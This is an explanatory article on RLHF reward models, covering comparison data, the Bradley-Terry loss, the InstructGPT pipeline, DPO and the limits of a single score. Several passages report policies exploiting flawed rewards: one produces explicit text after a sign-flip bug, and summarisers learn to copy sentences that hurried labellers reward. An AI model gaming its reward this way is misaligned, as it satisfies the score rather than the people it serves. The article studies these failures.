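# Reward models for RLHF and the role of base model capability in training them

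## What is a reward model, and why learn one from comparisons?

A reward model is a language model retrained to judge text. It takes a prompt and a response and rates the response, usually with a single number. A higher number should mean that people would like the response better. Developers then use these numbers to train a second language model. This procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), and it helped turn programs that continued a passage of text into chat assistants such as ChatGPT.

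Most reward models learn from comparisons. Each comparison records which of two responses to the same prompt a person, called the labeller, preferred. Developers usually build a reward model for text by retraining a language model that already has some command of grammar and facts, so the quality of the reward model's scores may depend on that earlier model as well as on the labellers.

### The basic terms

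A language model produces text one token at a time, where a token is a word or a piece of one. Developers first train it to predict the next token across a very large body of text, which produces a pretrained model. In *Lecture 2* of an online course on RLHF, Lambert gives the example of a prompt that asks for a one-sentence explanation of why the sky is blue. Answer A credits Rayleigh scattering, in which molecules in the air scatter the short blue wavelengths of sunlight more than the long ones. Answer B says that light interacts with the atmosphere "and stuff" and that it's basically just physics. A pretrained model might produce either answer, or it might follow the question with nine more questions, because questions on web pages often come in lists. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) point out in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* that predicting the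 next token of a web page is a different objective from doing what a user asks.

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) narrows that gap. People write good responses to a set of prompts, and the model trains on these demonstrations with the same next-token objective, usually computing the loss only on the response tokens. The supervised model will answer the question about the sky instead of extending it.

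The remaining terms come from reinforcement learning. A policy is a rule that assigns a probability to each possible next action, given everything that has happened so far. For a language model, the history is the prompt plus the tokens already written, and the action is the next token, so the model is the policy. A reward is a number measuring how well things went. *The History and Risks of Reinforcement Learning and Human Feedback* (Lambert, Gilbert and Zick, 2023) traces the word to the psychology of animal conditioning. Reinforcement learning lets the policy act, then uses the rewards to adjust its weights so that actions with high rewards become more likely.

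In a video game, the score can serve as the reward. Explaining why the sky is blue has no built-in score, so a reward model provides one. It assigns a single number to each complete response. For example, it might give answer A a 1.3 and answer B a −0.4, and training then pushes the policy towards responses like A.

### Why imitation is not enough

If people can write good answers, it might seem sufficient to collect more of them and keep fine-tuning. Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, give several reasons why this falls short, and the first is in the objective itself. For a prompt x and a demonstration with tokens y₁, y₂ and so on, SFT minimises

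−Σₜ log π(yₜ | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁),

where π is the probability the model gives to each token. Only the probability of the demonstrator's own words enters the sum. Suppose the demonstrator wrote that air scatters "shorter" wavelengths more, and the model puts 70% on "shorter" and 30% on "longer". Three times in ten it will get the physics backwards. Suppose that elsewhere it puts 70% on "sunlight" and 30% on "light", which does no harm at all. Both cases add the same amount to the loss, about 0.36.

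Demonstrations also vary in quality, and SFT trains the model to imitate all of them. If a fifth of the training answers resembled answer B, a perfect imitator would write like answer B a fifth of the time. Stiennon and colleagues found that labellers preferred their RLHF models' summaries of Reddit posts to the summaries that users had written of their own posts. A third problem is that during SFT the model always continues text a person wrote, but in use it continues its own text, mistakes included, which it hasn't practised.

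Some tasks are ones that nobody can demonstrate. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, gave the example of simulated robots with many joints and non-human bodies. A person can't show such a robot how to move but can recognise when it moves well. Leike, Krueger and colleagues (2018), in *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*, based their research programme on the explicit assumption that, for many tasks, evaluating an outcome is easier than producing the right behaviour. They noted that judging a bare yes-or-no answer can be as hard as producing it, but that evaluation is easier again when the user also wants an explanation.

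The assumption seems right for the question about the sky, since plenty of people who couldn't have written answer A would pick it over answer B. But many of them would pick it because B is vague, without being able to check the explanation of scattering, and they might just as readily pick a fluent answer with the wavelengths reversed.

### Why compare, and not score?

Asking labellers to choose between two answers to the same prompt avoids a rating scale that could drift. In an early version of their work for *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) had labellers rate single answers from 1 to 10, but they dropped this method. Two good labellers would use the scale differently, so the ratings needed normalising before anyone could combine them. When many ratings bunched at 7 and 8, a careless labeller could get past quality checks with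 a simple strategy. Labellers also adjusted their standards as the policy improved, so a 7 late in training no longer meant what it had meant early on.

There is more direct evidence from outside language modelling. Shah, Parekh and colleagues (2014), in *When is it Better to Compare than to Score?*, ran seven experiments on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs. They gave each task to 100 people and assigned each person at random to a version that asked for numbers or a version that asked which of two items was larger or better. Afterwards they converted the numbers into comparisons and counted errors in both. Comparing gave fewer errors and took less time in all seven. For distances between cities the error rate was 17% for people who compared and 46% for people who gave numbers, and the median time fell from 305 seconds to 84. The gap was smallest, 29% against 31%,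 for rating advertising taglines, which is arguably the task most like judging chat answers. (That task has no correct answer, so "error" there means disagreement between subjects.)

A comparison carries at most one bit, while a rating can in principle carry several. Shah and colleagues worked out when comparisons nevertheless give more accurate estimates. For d items and n measurements, the expected squared error per item is dσ²/n for direct scores, where σ² is the variance of the noise in a single score. For comparisons, the error shrinks at the same rate in n, up to constant factors, but depends on the noise of a comparison instead of the noise of a score. Comparisons therefore give lower error only when their noise is low enough.

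Christiano and colleagues also chose comparisons because people gave them more consistently than scores. Their experiment comparing the two didn't test this, because it used simulated labels computed from the true reward. On the robot tasks, predicting comparisons worked much better than predicting scores, probably because the rewards varied so much in scale. On Atari games, neither was consistently better. The case for comparisons is good but not overwhelming, and it depends more on how people give feedback than on any mathematical advantage.

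Even comparisons are noisy. In Ziegler et al., two of the researchers agreed about 60% of the time when each picked the best of four texts, compared with 25% by chance. In Stiennon et al., the researchers agreed with one another 73% of the time when choosing between two summaries.

### Why a learned scorer?

A policy produces far more responses during training than labellers can practically compare, so a reward model supplies the reward in their place. It learns from the responses people have judged and generalises to the rest. Ziegler and colleagues trained each policy on 2 million sampled responses with at most 60,000 human labels, or more than 30 responses per label. For their simplest tasks they used 5,000 labels, or 400 responses per label.

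Leike and colleagues saw a further advantage in keeping the reward model separate from the policy. Developers can examine the policy's training objective separately from how well the policy achieves it, and they can swap in a stronger policy without collecting the judgements again. Ziegler and colleagues tried using one network for both, hoping that what the policy learned would improve the reward model. They couldn't get it to work because the two tasks had such unequal amounts of data.

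The policy learns to produce whatever scores highly, as one of their accidents showed. A bug flipped the sign of the reward, along with the sign of the term that kept the text natural. Labellers had been told to rate sexually explicit continuations very low, so the policy learned to write fluent, sexually explicit text whatever the opening. The researchers were asleep during training and noticed only after it had finished.

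### Where the method came from

Stiennon and colleagues credit the approach to learning to rank, the branch of machine learning used to order search results. In *Learning to Rank using Gradient Descent*, Burges, Shaked and colleagues (2005) trained a neural network at Microsoft on pairs of search results for the same query. The network gave each result a real-valued score, and a logistic function of the difference between two scores gave the probability that one result should rank above the other. Scoring each result separately was practical, whereas running a network on every pair of up to 1,000 documents would have been far too slow. Reward models for RLHF kept both the separate scores and the logistic function of their difference.

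Earlier researchers had used human preferences as a training signal for small control problems. Christiano and colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind scaled the idea up to deep reinforcement learning. Their system ran three processes at once. A policy acted in a simulated world, while a person watched pairs of clips one or two seconds long and said which was better. A neural network was fitted to these answers as a reward function, which was used to train the policy. Each judgement took the person three to five seconds.

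On eight simulated robot tasks, a policy trained with 700 human comparisons performed nearly as well as one trained on the true reward. Seven Atari games were harder. With 5,500 human comparisons, the policy learned a good deal on most of them but never beat the first level of Qbert, perhaps because short clips of that game are confusing. On Enduro, a driving game, it did better than the same kind of agent trained on the real score, because labellers rewarded any progress towards passing other cars, while a beginner could learn almost nothing from the score. The human-feedback results are single runs, so small differences mean little. A simulated one-legged robot also learned to do backflips, a task with no score to compare against, from 900 comparisons collected in less than an hour.

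Christiano and colleagues also tried collecting all the comparisons at the start. In Pong, this sometimes produced a policy that had learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, so rallies went on indefinitely. The reward function had captured part of the goal from the early clips, and the policy then moved into situations those clips didn't cover.

None of this work used a pretrained model, so the reward network had to learn about robots and games from the comparisons. Ziegler and colleagues then applied the method to text with GPT-2, a pretrained model of 774 million parameters. They started the reward model from the language model's weights because they reasoned that judging text requires understanding language. This was the first, or nearly the first, such work on large pretrained language models. Böhm and colleagues learned a reward function for summaries from human evaluations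 in the same year.

Ziegler and colleagues first trained a model to continue book excerpts in a happy or vividly descriptive style. With 5,000 labels, each a choice of the best of four continuations, labellers preferred the new policy to the original model 88% of the time for happiness and 86% for description. Using four times as many labels made almost no difference. They suggested that so few labels were enough because pretrained language models can learn to classify sentiment from very few examples, as earlier work had shown. If so, the labels mainly had to identify something the starting model could already represent.

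Summarising went less well. With 60,000 labels, the policy mostly learned to copy, lifting whole sentences 71% of the time from Reddit posts and 98% of the time from news articles. Labellers still preferred its summaries to human-written ones in 96% of cases for Reddit posts and 84% for news articles. Copying is a safe way to be accurate and is quick to check, which may be what hurried labellers were rewarding. The reward model had fitted its labels, but the researchers doubted that the labels measured good summarising.

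### The pipeline, and where a starting model enters it

By 2022 the procedure had settled into the form Ouyang and colleagues used for InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. It starts with a pretrained model, in their case GPT-3, and has three stages.

1. **Supervised fine-tuning.** Labellers write demonstrations, and the pretrained model trains on them. Ouyang and colleagues had about 13,000 prompts for this stage.
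2. **Reward modelling.** The supervised model writes several responses to each prompt and labellers rank them. The reward model then learns to give higher scores to the responses that labellers preferred. This stage used 33,000 prompts.
3. **Reinforcement learning.** The policy writes responses to a further 31,000 prompts, with no human labels. The reward model scores each response, and an algorithm called proximal policy optimization (PPO) updates the policy.

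Developers can repeat the second and third stages, with labellers comparing responses from the latest policy.

This pipeline reuses existing models at several points. The supervised model wrote most of the responses that labellers ranked, so its outputs largely determined the kinds of good and bad answers in the reward model's training data. The reward model itself started as a copy of the supervised model, with the token-prediction layer replaced by one that outputs a single number. The policy started as another copy. In the third stage, a penalty on the KL divergence discouraged the policy from moving too far from the supervised model. KL divergence measures how much the policy's distribution over responses differs from the supervised model's. PPO also needs a value function, a network that estimates how much reward a partly written response will receive once complete, and Ouyang and colleagues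 initialized it from the reward model.

A better model could therefore write better candidates, judge them better, or be a better policy before training on the reward begins. An experiment that upgrades every copy of the model together can't separate these effects.

The pretrained model has been trained only to predict text, and the supervised model is the pretrained model after further training on demonstrations. The starting model is the checkpoint that a reward model's weights begin from. It can be either of these, and papers often call it the "base model" in both cases. Ziegler and colleagues started from the pretrained model for their work on summaries, while Stiennon and colleagues started from a supervised one. The starting model can also differ in size from the policy. Ouyang and colleagues used reward models of 6 billion parameters even for a policy of 175 billion, partly to save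 computing power and partly because training the reward model at the larger size could be unstable.

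## How do human comparisons become a scoring function?

A reward model is a language model with a new final layer, and training on comparisons teaches it to give higher scores to the responses people chose.

### Replacing the output layer

As a language model processes a text from left to right, it computes a hidden state at each token. This is a list of numbers, typically a few thousand of them, that encodes the text up to that point. The output layer normally multiplies the hidden state by a large matrix to give one number for each token in the vocabulary. For InstructGPT, Ouyang and colleagues replaced it with a layer that projects the hidden state to one number. If h is the hidden state and v is a list of weights of the same length, the score of response y to prompt x is

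r(x, y) = v · h(x, y).

Developers take h from the end of the response because the hidden state at any token depends only on that token and the ones before it, so only the last one reflects the full text. A score taken halfway through answer B on the colour of the sky would miss the "and stuff". Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2024) used the token that marks the end of the response in *HelpSteer2-Preference*.

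Stiennon and colleagues set v to random values, so the reward model's scores are meaningless before training. Training then adjusts v and the rest of the network together. But v is only a few thousand numbers out of billions, and all the other weights begin with their values from the starting model. If the hidden state already differs between a correct account of scattering and a garbled one, training mostly has to find the direction of that difference.

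### The Bradley–Terry loss

A labeller who picks answer A over answer B supplies no target value for either score. Training therefore needs an assumption that connects scores to choices. The usual one is the Bradley–Terry model, which the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It gives each response a hidden quality r and sets the probability that a person prefers A to B at

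P(A ≻ B) = exp(r_A) / (exp(r_A) + exp(r_B)).

Dividing the top and bottom by exp(r_A) leaves only the difference between the two scores:

P(A ≻ B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r_A − r_B))) = σ(r_A − r_B).

Here σ is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1. The log odds of preferring A therefore equal the gap between the scores. Equal scores give a 50% chance that A is preferred, a gap of 1 in A's favor gives 73%, and a gap of 3 gives 95%.

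Training looks for the weights that make the recorded choices as probable as possible. If the choices are independent, the probability of the whole dataset is the product of the probabilities of the single choices. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, and flipping the sign gives a quantity to minimise. For one comparison with winner w and loser l, that quantity is

loss = −log σ(r_w − r_l).

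Suppose a half-trained reward model gives answer A a score of 1.2 and answer B a score of 0.4. The gap is 0.8, so the model predicts that 69% of people would choose A. If the labeller chose A, the loss is −log 0.69, or 0.37. If the labeller chose B, which the model gave a probability of only 0.31, the loss is −log 0.31, or 1.17.

The derivative of the loss with respect to the score gap is −(1 − σ(r_w − r_l)). Its size is the probability the model gave to the labeller preferring the other response. Each training step raises the winner's score and lowers the loser's in proportion to this probability.

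| Winner's score minus loser's | Predicted probability of the label | Loss | Size of the gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| −3 | 0.05 | 3.05 | 0.95 |
| −0.8 | 0.31 | 1.17 | 0.69 |
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.69 | 0.50 |
| 0.8 | 0.69 | 0.37 | 0.31 |
| 3 | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.05 |

Pairs that the model already ranks correctly by a wide margin contribute almost nothing, so most of the training signal comes from close pairs and pairs the model ranks wrongly. But a labeller's mistake on an obvious pair is indistinguishable in training from a large error by the model, so it pushes the scores in the wrong direction at nearly full strength.

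With enough labels for each pair, labelling mistakes balance out. Suppose 100 people compare A with B, and 69 choose A. When A's score is 0.8 higher than B's, each of those 69 labels contributes a gradient of 0.31 towards widening the gap, and each of the other 31 contributes 0.69 towards narrowing it. Both totals are 21.4, so the gap stays at 0.8, the log odds of the choices. But most datasets have only one or a few labels for each pair. With a single label, there is no opposing gradient, and the gradient from that label shrinks without ever reaching zero, so a network large enough to memorise the pair can keep widening the gap for as long as training goes on.

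### What the loss leaves undetermined

Scores of 101.2 and 100.4 would fit the labels exactly as well as 1.2 and 0.4. More generally, *From Approximation to Emergence* (Zhao, 2026) shows that adding any quantity c(x) that depends only on the prompt to every score doesn't change the predicted preferences, because c(x) cancels when one score is subtracted from the other. Since c(x) can be different for every prompt, an answer about the sky that scores 1.2 isn't necessarily better than a story about a frog that scores 0.9.

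The scores also have no natural range. The best model that Wang and colleagues trained with a Bradley–Terry loss gave scores from −33.5 to 2.65 on RewardBench, a standard test of 2,985 prompts, each with a better and a worse response. But the differences between scores matter, because they determine the predicted preference. Doubling every score would turn the gap of 0.8 into 1.6 and raise the predicted preference from 69% to 83%.

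Before reinforcement learning, developers usually choose a zero point for the reward model's scores. Ouyang and colleagues shifted the scores so that their labellers' demonstrations averaged 0, and Stiennon and colleagues did the same with the human-written summaries in their dataset. A positive score then means, very roughly, that a response is better than what a person wrote. The shift subtracts the same number from every score, so it does not change the differences between prompts.

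In principle, those differences don't harm the policy, because adding the same constant to the score of every response to a prompt doesn't favour any of them. In practice, they add noise to training unless the algorithm removes them. PPO relies on its value function to estimate them. Wang and colleagues also tried REINFORCE, a simpler algorithm. They sampled four responses to each prompt and subtracted the average score of the other three from each response's score, which cancels the constant exactly.

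Reward scores have no fixed range, which can also make penalties awkward to set. In *Nemotron-Cascade*, Wang, Lee and colleagues (2025) wanted to penalise responses that answered an English prompt partly in another language. No fixed score meant "very bad", so they gave such a response the lowest score in the batch minus 10.

### InstructGPT's recipe

Ouyang and colleagues had labellers rank four to nine responses to each prompt, which is quicker than presenting the pairs one by one. A ranking of K responses contains K(K − 1)/2 pairs, so four responses give 6 comparisons and nine give 36. The 33,000 prompts therefore gave roughly 200,000 to 1.2 million comparisons, before the researchers dropped the pairs that labellers had marked as tied.

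When Ouyang and colleagues shuffled all these pairs together and trained on them in random order, the reward model overfitted within a single epoch (one pass through the data), fitting the training pairs at the expense of new ones. In a ranking of nine, every response appears in eight pairs. Shuffling scatters those pairs across the dataset, so the weights update on the same response up to eight separate times in one epoch. Even without this repetition, the model overfitted after the first epoch.

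The pairs also contain less information than the same number of independent comparisons would. Ranking nine responses produces 36 pairs, but the eight comparisons between neighbours imply the other 28. Treating all 36 as independent evidence counts one labeller's judgement repeatedly.

They solved this by keeping all the pairs from a prompt together as one element of a batch, the group of examples used for a single weight update. The network scores each of the nine responses once, the 36 losses come from those nine scores, and their average is used in one update. Averaging makes a prompt with nine responses count no more than one with four. The method also saves a good deal of computing, since the network doesn't process a response again for every pair it belongs to. Ouyang and colleagues reported much better accuracy and loss on held-out comparisons.

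Each batch held 64 prompts with up to 36 comparisons each, for a maximum of 2,304 comparisons. One epoch over 33,000 prompts took only about 500 updates. Changing the learning rate by up to 50% made little difference, but extra epochs quickly made the model worse on held-out data. That fits how the loss behaves on pairs with a single label, where further training can always reduce the loss by widening existing gaps between scores.

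Wang, Lee and colleagues were still using this recipe in December 2025, now with a 72-billion-parameter chat model and 82,000 pairs. They put a linear layer on the last hidden state and trained it with the Bradley–Terry loss. They also tried training for longer, but one epoch again worked best.

### What a score gap predicts

If the Bradley–Terry assumption holds, the gap between two responses' scores predicts how often people will prefer the higher-scoring one. For example, a gap of 0.8 predicts that they will prefer it 69% of the time. These predictions are called calibrated when they match the observed frequencies.

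In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) at Anthropic tested whether differences in reward model scores accurately predict human preferences. Crowdworkers chatted with language models and chose between two responses at each turn. For the helpfulness data, they asked for assistance and picked the more helpful and honest response. For the harmlessness data, they tried to provoke the model and picked the more harmful response, so the rejected response was the better one. The researchers then plotted how often the response with the higher score was the better one according to the crowdworker, for held-out pairs with a score gap of Δ. For a calibrated model, this frequency should follow the curve 1/(1 + e^−Δ).

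When a reward model was trained and tested only on helpfulness data, the gap between two responses' scores very accurately predicted how often crowdworkers preferred the higher-scoring one. A model trained on helpfulness and harmlessness together was slightly under-confident, meaning crowdworkers preferred the higher-scoring response a little more often than the gap predicted. This error is fairly harmless because, if all the gaps are somewhat too small, the ranking of responses stays the same and the effect on reinforcement learning is like a slightly stronger KL penalty.

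When a reward model is calibrated, developers can use its scores to predict how often people will prefer one model's responses to another's, then check the prediction with people. If a policy's average score is 0.8 higher than another's, people should prefer its responses about 69% of the time. Bai and colleagues also converted scores to Elo, the chess rating system, at about 174 points per unit of score, so a gap of 0.8 equals about 139 Elo points.

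These forecasts apply only to responses like the ones in the training data. Bai and colleagues kept a comparison only if the crowdworker chose a preference stronger than the weakest option, so the result covers pairs that people found reasonably easy to separate. The reward model was also less accurate on pairs in which both responses scored highly. Some of that drop is expected because two good responses tend to have similar scores, but they thought that telling good responses apart might also require more capability and that the data contained too few examples.

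The reward models were confidently wrong on some hand-written test cases. In the worst of these, the better response to a question about US presidential elections was an admission of ignorance, while the worse one was a polished explanation that put the total number of electors at 270 instead of 538. The reward models strongly preferred the incorrect explanation. Bai and colleagues suggested that the hand-written text may have misled the models because they had trained only on responses written by language models.

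### Using ratings, or the strength of a preference

When labellers only pick the better of two responses, their choice doesn't record how much better that response is. *A Systematic Analysis of Base Model Choice for Reward Modeling* (Ahrabian, Jandaghi and colleagues, 2025) identifies regression on several rated attributes as the main alternative to Bradley–Terry training. For this method, labellers rate each response separately, and the reward model learns to predict the ratings by minimising squared error.

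Nvidia's HelpSteer2 dataset rates responses on five-point scales for helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. A regression model trained on this data has five outputs instead of one. Reinforcement learning still needs a single reward, so developers have to choose how much weight each attribute gets. Ahrabian and colleagues searched for the weights that best reproduced a held-out set of comparisons.

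The two approaches are hard to compare fairly because they need different labels. Wang, Bukharin and colleagues therefore collected both kinds for the same pairs of responses. People who rated both responses on the five attributes also said which one they preferred and whether it was slightly better, better or much better. This gave 6,766 training pairs with both kinds of label. The researchers trained a 70-billion-parameter chat model on each kind and tested the resulting models on RewardBench.

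They also tried two ways of using the strength m of a preference, which is 1, 2 or 3. The margin loss, −log σ(r_w − r_l − m), requires a wider gap between the two rewards when the preference is stronger. The scaled loss, −m log σ(r_w − r_l), multiplies the ordinary loss by m. For a pair with a gap of 0.8 and a strength of 3, the ordinary loss is 0.37, the margin loss is 2.31 and the scaled loss is 1.11.

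| Training method | RewardBench score |
|---|---|
| Regression on all five attributes | 92.4 |
| Regression on helpfulness only | 93.0 |
| Bradley–Terry, ordinary loss | 91.5 |
| Bradley–Terry, margin loss | 91.5 |
| Bradley–Terry, scaled loss | 92.7 |
| Scaled loss, starting from the helpfulness regression model | 93.7 |

On a test of this size, chance alone can move a score by about half a point, so the best regression model and the best Bradley–Terry model are effectively tied. Wang and colleagues concluded that the format matters less than using all the information in the labels. This is slightly surprising given the evidence that people compare responses more reliably than they rate them. But in this study several people judged each pair and the researchers discarded outlying judgements, which removes much of the noise that makes ratings a poor choice. The comparisons also came from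 people who had just rated both responses, so they weren't independent of the ratings.

The comparisons captured preferences that the ratings missed. When two responses had the same helpfulness rating, labellers still had a consistent preference between them 45.5% of the time. This probably explains why training on ratings first and comparisons second gave the best result in the table.

One practical advantage of ratings is their fixed scale. A predicted helpfulness of 4 means perfectly helpful whatever the prompt, so developers can use a regression model to discard every training example that scores below 3. With Bradley–Terry scores, they can only keep the best of several responses to the same prompt. If the loss also includes a margin or a weight for preference strength, the gap between two scores no longer translates directly into the share of people who would choose the higher-scoring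 response.

Reward models can also learn from comparisons without the Bradley–Terry loss. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) tested an ordinary classifier that treats each response as a separate example that either won or lost. It generally did better than the Bradley–Terry models on two datasets, HelpSteer2's predecessor and UltraFeedback. Comparing responses to different prompts also worked better than comparing responses to the same prompt, especially when the same-prompt responses were very similar. Cross-prompt comparisons constrain the constant that the usual loss leaves free. However, the labels in these experiments came from an existing reward model, which can score any two texts. A person might struggle to say whether an explanation of the sky is better than a story about a frog.

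### A policy that implies its own reward

Direct preference optimization (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023, does away with the separate reward model. It rests on a fact about the objective that RLHF tries to maximise. For a given prompt, that objective is the expected reward minus a penalty for moving away from a reference model π_ref, usually the supervised model:

E[r(x, y)] − β KL(π ‖ π_ref).

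The number β sets the size of the penalty. Zhao finds the best possible policy by setting the derivative with respect to each response's probability to zero, while requiring the probabilities to add up to 1. The solution is

π(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x),

where Z(x) is whatever makes the probabilities sum to 1. The ideal policy is thus the reference model with each response made more or less likely according to its reward. With β = 0.1, a score gap of 0.8 multiplies the odds of answer A over answer B by e⁸, or about 3,000.

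Solving the same equation for the reward gives

r(x, y) = β log(π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)) + β log Z(x).

Nobody can calculate Z(x), which is a sum over every possible response. But it depends only on the prompt, so it is one of the constants that cancel in the Bradley–Terry loss. Substituting the rest of the expression for the reward gives the DPO loss:

−log σ(β [log(π(y_w | x)/π_ref(y_w | x)) − log(π(y_l | x)/π_ref(y_l | x))]).

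This contains only probabilities that the two language models can compute, so developers can train the policy on the comparisons directly. Take β = 0.1 again, and suppose that training has raised the log probability of answer A by 5 and lowered that of answer B by 3. The implied score gap is 0.1 × 8 = 0.8, and the predicted preference is once more 69%. (A rise of 5 is less dramatic than it sounds. Over a 50-token answer, it makes each token about 10% more likely.)

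A policy trained with DPO can therefore also serve as a reward model. Its score for a response is β times the change in that response's log probability since training began, so a response doesn't score higher just because it was already likely before training.

The implied reward inherits the properties of the Bradley–Terry loss, including a gradient that never quite reaches zero. Zhao describes a variant called IPO that replaces the logistic loss with the squared distance from a target gap, so training has a stopping point.

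The equation connects DPO to the ideal solution of the RLHF objective, but DPO trains on the responses in the dataset, while a separate reward model can keep scoring new ones as the policy changes. In Wang, Bukharin and colleagues' experiments, three versions of DPO scored about 53 on Arena Hard, a set of difficult prompts with GPT-4 Turbo as the judge. With their best reward model, PPO scored 58.6 and REINFORCE scored 85.0, compared with 55.7 for the model they started from. The comparison somewhat favors the separate reward model, because it had also learned from ratings that DPO never used. The wide gap between PPO and REINFORCE also suggests that the choice of algorithm mattered at least as much as having a separate reward model.

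DPO also uses the same network as both judge and policy. Wang, Lee and colleagues instead used a separate 72-billion-parameter reward model to train policies of 8 and 14 billion parameters.

### Where a single score falls short

The Bradley–Terry model assumes that each answer has a single score and that the gap between two scores determines how often people prefer one answer to the other. If 69% of people prefer A to B and 69% prefer B to C, the two score gaps of 0.8 add up to 1.6, so 83% must prefer A to C. But a group's preferences can form a cycle. Suppose three labellers compare three answers. One cares most about accuracy and ranks them A, B, C. Another wants brevity and ranks them B, C, A. The third wants a friendly tone and ranks them C, A, B. Two out of three then prefer A to B, two out of three prefer B to C, and two out of three prefer C to A.

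No set of scores can reproduce this cycle. The Bradley–Terry loss is lowest when all three scores are equal, which predicts a 50% chance of either response being preferred in every pair. If the scores differ, they contradict the majority on at least one pair and match individual labels at most 56% of the time. A model that took both responses as input and predicted the choice directly could reach 67%.

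Each labeller in the example is consistent, and only pooling their choices produces the cycle. InstructGPT's labellers ranked responses, which would have hidden any cycles within one person's preferences, because a ranking can't contain them.

Disagreement among labellers can be a problem even when it doesn't produce a cycle. If 69% of labellers always want the technical answer and 31% always want the simple one, the fitted reward gap between the two answers is 0.8. It would also be 0.8 if every labeller were unsure and chose the technical answer 69% of the time. A policy that favours the technical answer suits everyone fairly well in the second case, but fails the same 31% of people every time in the first. A well-calibrated reward model could give the same forecast in both cases, so Bai and colleagues' test can't distinguish them. Zhao warns that a reward model can also be highly accurate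 on held-out comparisons while systematically failing a minority of labellers.

Ouyang and colleagues tested how well reward models predict the preferences of new people. They split their labellers into five groups, trained on four and tested on the fifth, rotating through all five. Accuracy was 69.6% on the held-out group, compared with 72.4% on the training groups. Among these labellers, at least, most of the preferences the models learned were shared. But all of them had passed a screening test that selected partly for agreement with the researchers, so the result is weak evidence about groups with very different tastes.

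Developers also tend to remove disagreement before training. Wang, Bukharin and colleagues kept the three most similar judgements of each pair, dropped the 10% of pairs on which even those were far apart, and then dropped the pairs whose average preference rounded to zero, another 22% of the samples. Agreement rose from 0.49 to 0.88 on a scale where 1 is perfect, although keeping only the most similar judgements would raise agreement in any dataset. They removed contested pairs because these add noise, so the reward model trains on very few of them. It will still give each response a definite score when a similar pair comes up during reinforcement learning.

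## How did reward models turn text predictors into chat assistants?

The first summarising policies trained on human comparisons mostly learned to copy, and the researchers suspected the labels were the cause. In 2020, Stiennon and colleagues, including several of the same researchers, tried again with much closer supervision of the labelling. They sent out comparisons in large batches, trained each labeller, answered questions in a shared chat room and kept checking the labellers' judgements against their own. Labellers agreed with the researchers 77% of the time, slightly more often than the researchers agreed with one another.

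### Summaries of Reddit posts

The posts came from Reddit users who had added their own short summaries. Stiennon and colleagues kept 123,169 of about 3 million posts, all with summaries of 24 to 48 tokens, to reduce the effect of length. They fine-tuned models on these summaries, then trained the reward models on 64,832 comparisons.

Labellers preferred summaries from a 1.3-billion-parameter policy to the Reddit users' own 61% of the time, compared with 43% for a supervised model ten times the size. For a 6.7-billion-parameter policy, the figure was about 70%. Labellers gave 45% of that policy's summaries a perfect 7 out of 7 for overall quality, compared with 20% of those from the supervised model of the same size and 23% of those by the Reddit users.

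Some of this improvement came from the policies learning to write longer summaries, which can cover more of a post. Length explains about a third of the gap between the 6.7-billion-parameter policy and its supervised counterpart, and an instruction to write a bit more might also have achieved that part of the improvement. After a correction for length, labellers still preferred the policy's summaries to the originals about 65% of the time.

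The policies also summarised news articles, although they had not been fine-tuned on any. The larger one did almost as well as a model of the same size that had trained on news summaries, even though its summaries were only about half as long. It had apparently learned something about summarising in general, as well as what labellers liked in summaries of Reddit posts.

The probability a supervised model assigns to a summary can serve as a crude quality score. On pairs of summaries written by the feedback-trained policies, this score agreed with labellers no more than half the time, while the reward models, which were trained on human comparisons, agreed with them 62% of the time. Using a bigger supervised model didn't reliably help, so scale alone did not make a text predictor's probabilities a usable measure of quality.

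The experiment lacks a fair baseline. The comparisons took thousands of hours of labelling, and Stiennon and colleagues couldn't afford to collect an equal amount of carefully written demonstrations as well. Their supervised models instead imitated whatever Reddit users had written. Comparisons clearly beat these mediocre demonstrations, but the experiment didn't test whether they would have beaten good ones that cost the same to collect.

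### The InstructGPT objective

Ouyang and colleagues moved from a single task to whatever OpenAI's customers typed into a test page for its models. Nearly half of these prompts asked for a piece of writing, and only about 18% involved classification or answering questions. The three training stages used quite different mixtures of prompts:

| Stage | Prompts from labellers | Prompts from customers | What labellers supplied |
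|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 11,295 | 1,430 | Demonstrations |
| Reward model | 6,623 | 26,584 | Rankings |
| Reinforcement learning | 0 | 31,144 | Nothing |

In the last stage, training maximises

E[r(x, y) − β log(π(y | x) / π_SFT(y | x))] + γ E[log π(z)],

where π is the policy, π_SFT is the supervised model and z is a passage from GPT-3's pretraining text.

The first two terms are the reward and the KL penalty. Stiennon and colleagues used the same penalty to keep the policy from settling on one kind of answer and to keep its responses similar to those the reward model was trained on. The last term is ordinary next-token prediction, which Ouyang and colleagues added because the policy was losing some of GPT-3's skills.

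They set β to 0.02, which is a light penalty. If answer A on the colour of the sky scores 1.3 and training has raised its log probability by 5, the penalty is 0.1 and the net reward is still 1.2. A score gain of 0.8 would outweigh the penalty until the log probability had risen by 40. Some penalty seems necessary, because labellers gave poor ratings to policies trained with β at 0. They also gave poor ratings with β at 2, and the best values were around 0.01 to 0.02.

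The whole run used 256,000 responses, or about eight per prompt. For the largest model, it used about 1.6% as much compute as pretraining GPT-3, while supervised fine-tuning used about 0.1%.

### From GPT-3 to InstructGPT

GPT-3 on its own did worst with labellers. Putting a few worked examples in front of each request improved it a lot, supervised fine-tuning improved it further, and reinforcement learning gave the best results. (The prompt with the worked examples came out of a small competition. Two of the researchers spent an hour each looking for a good one, and the reward model's score decided the winner.)

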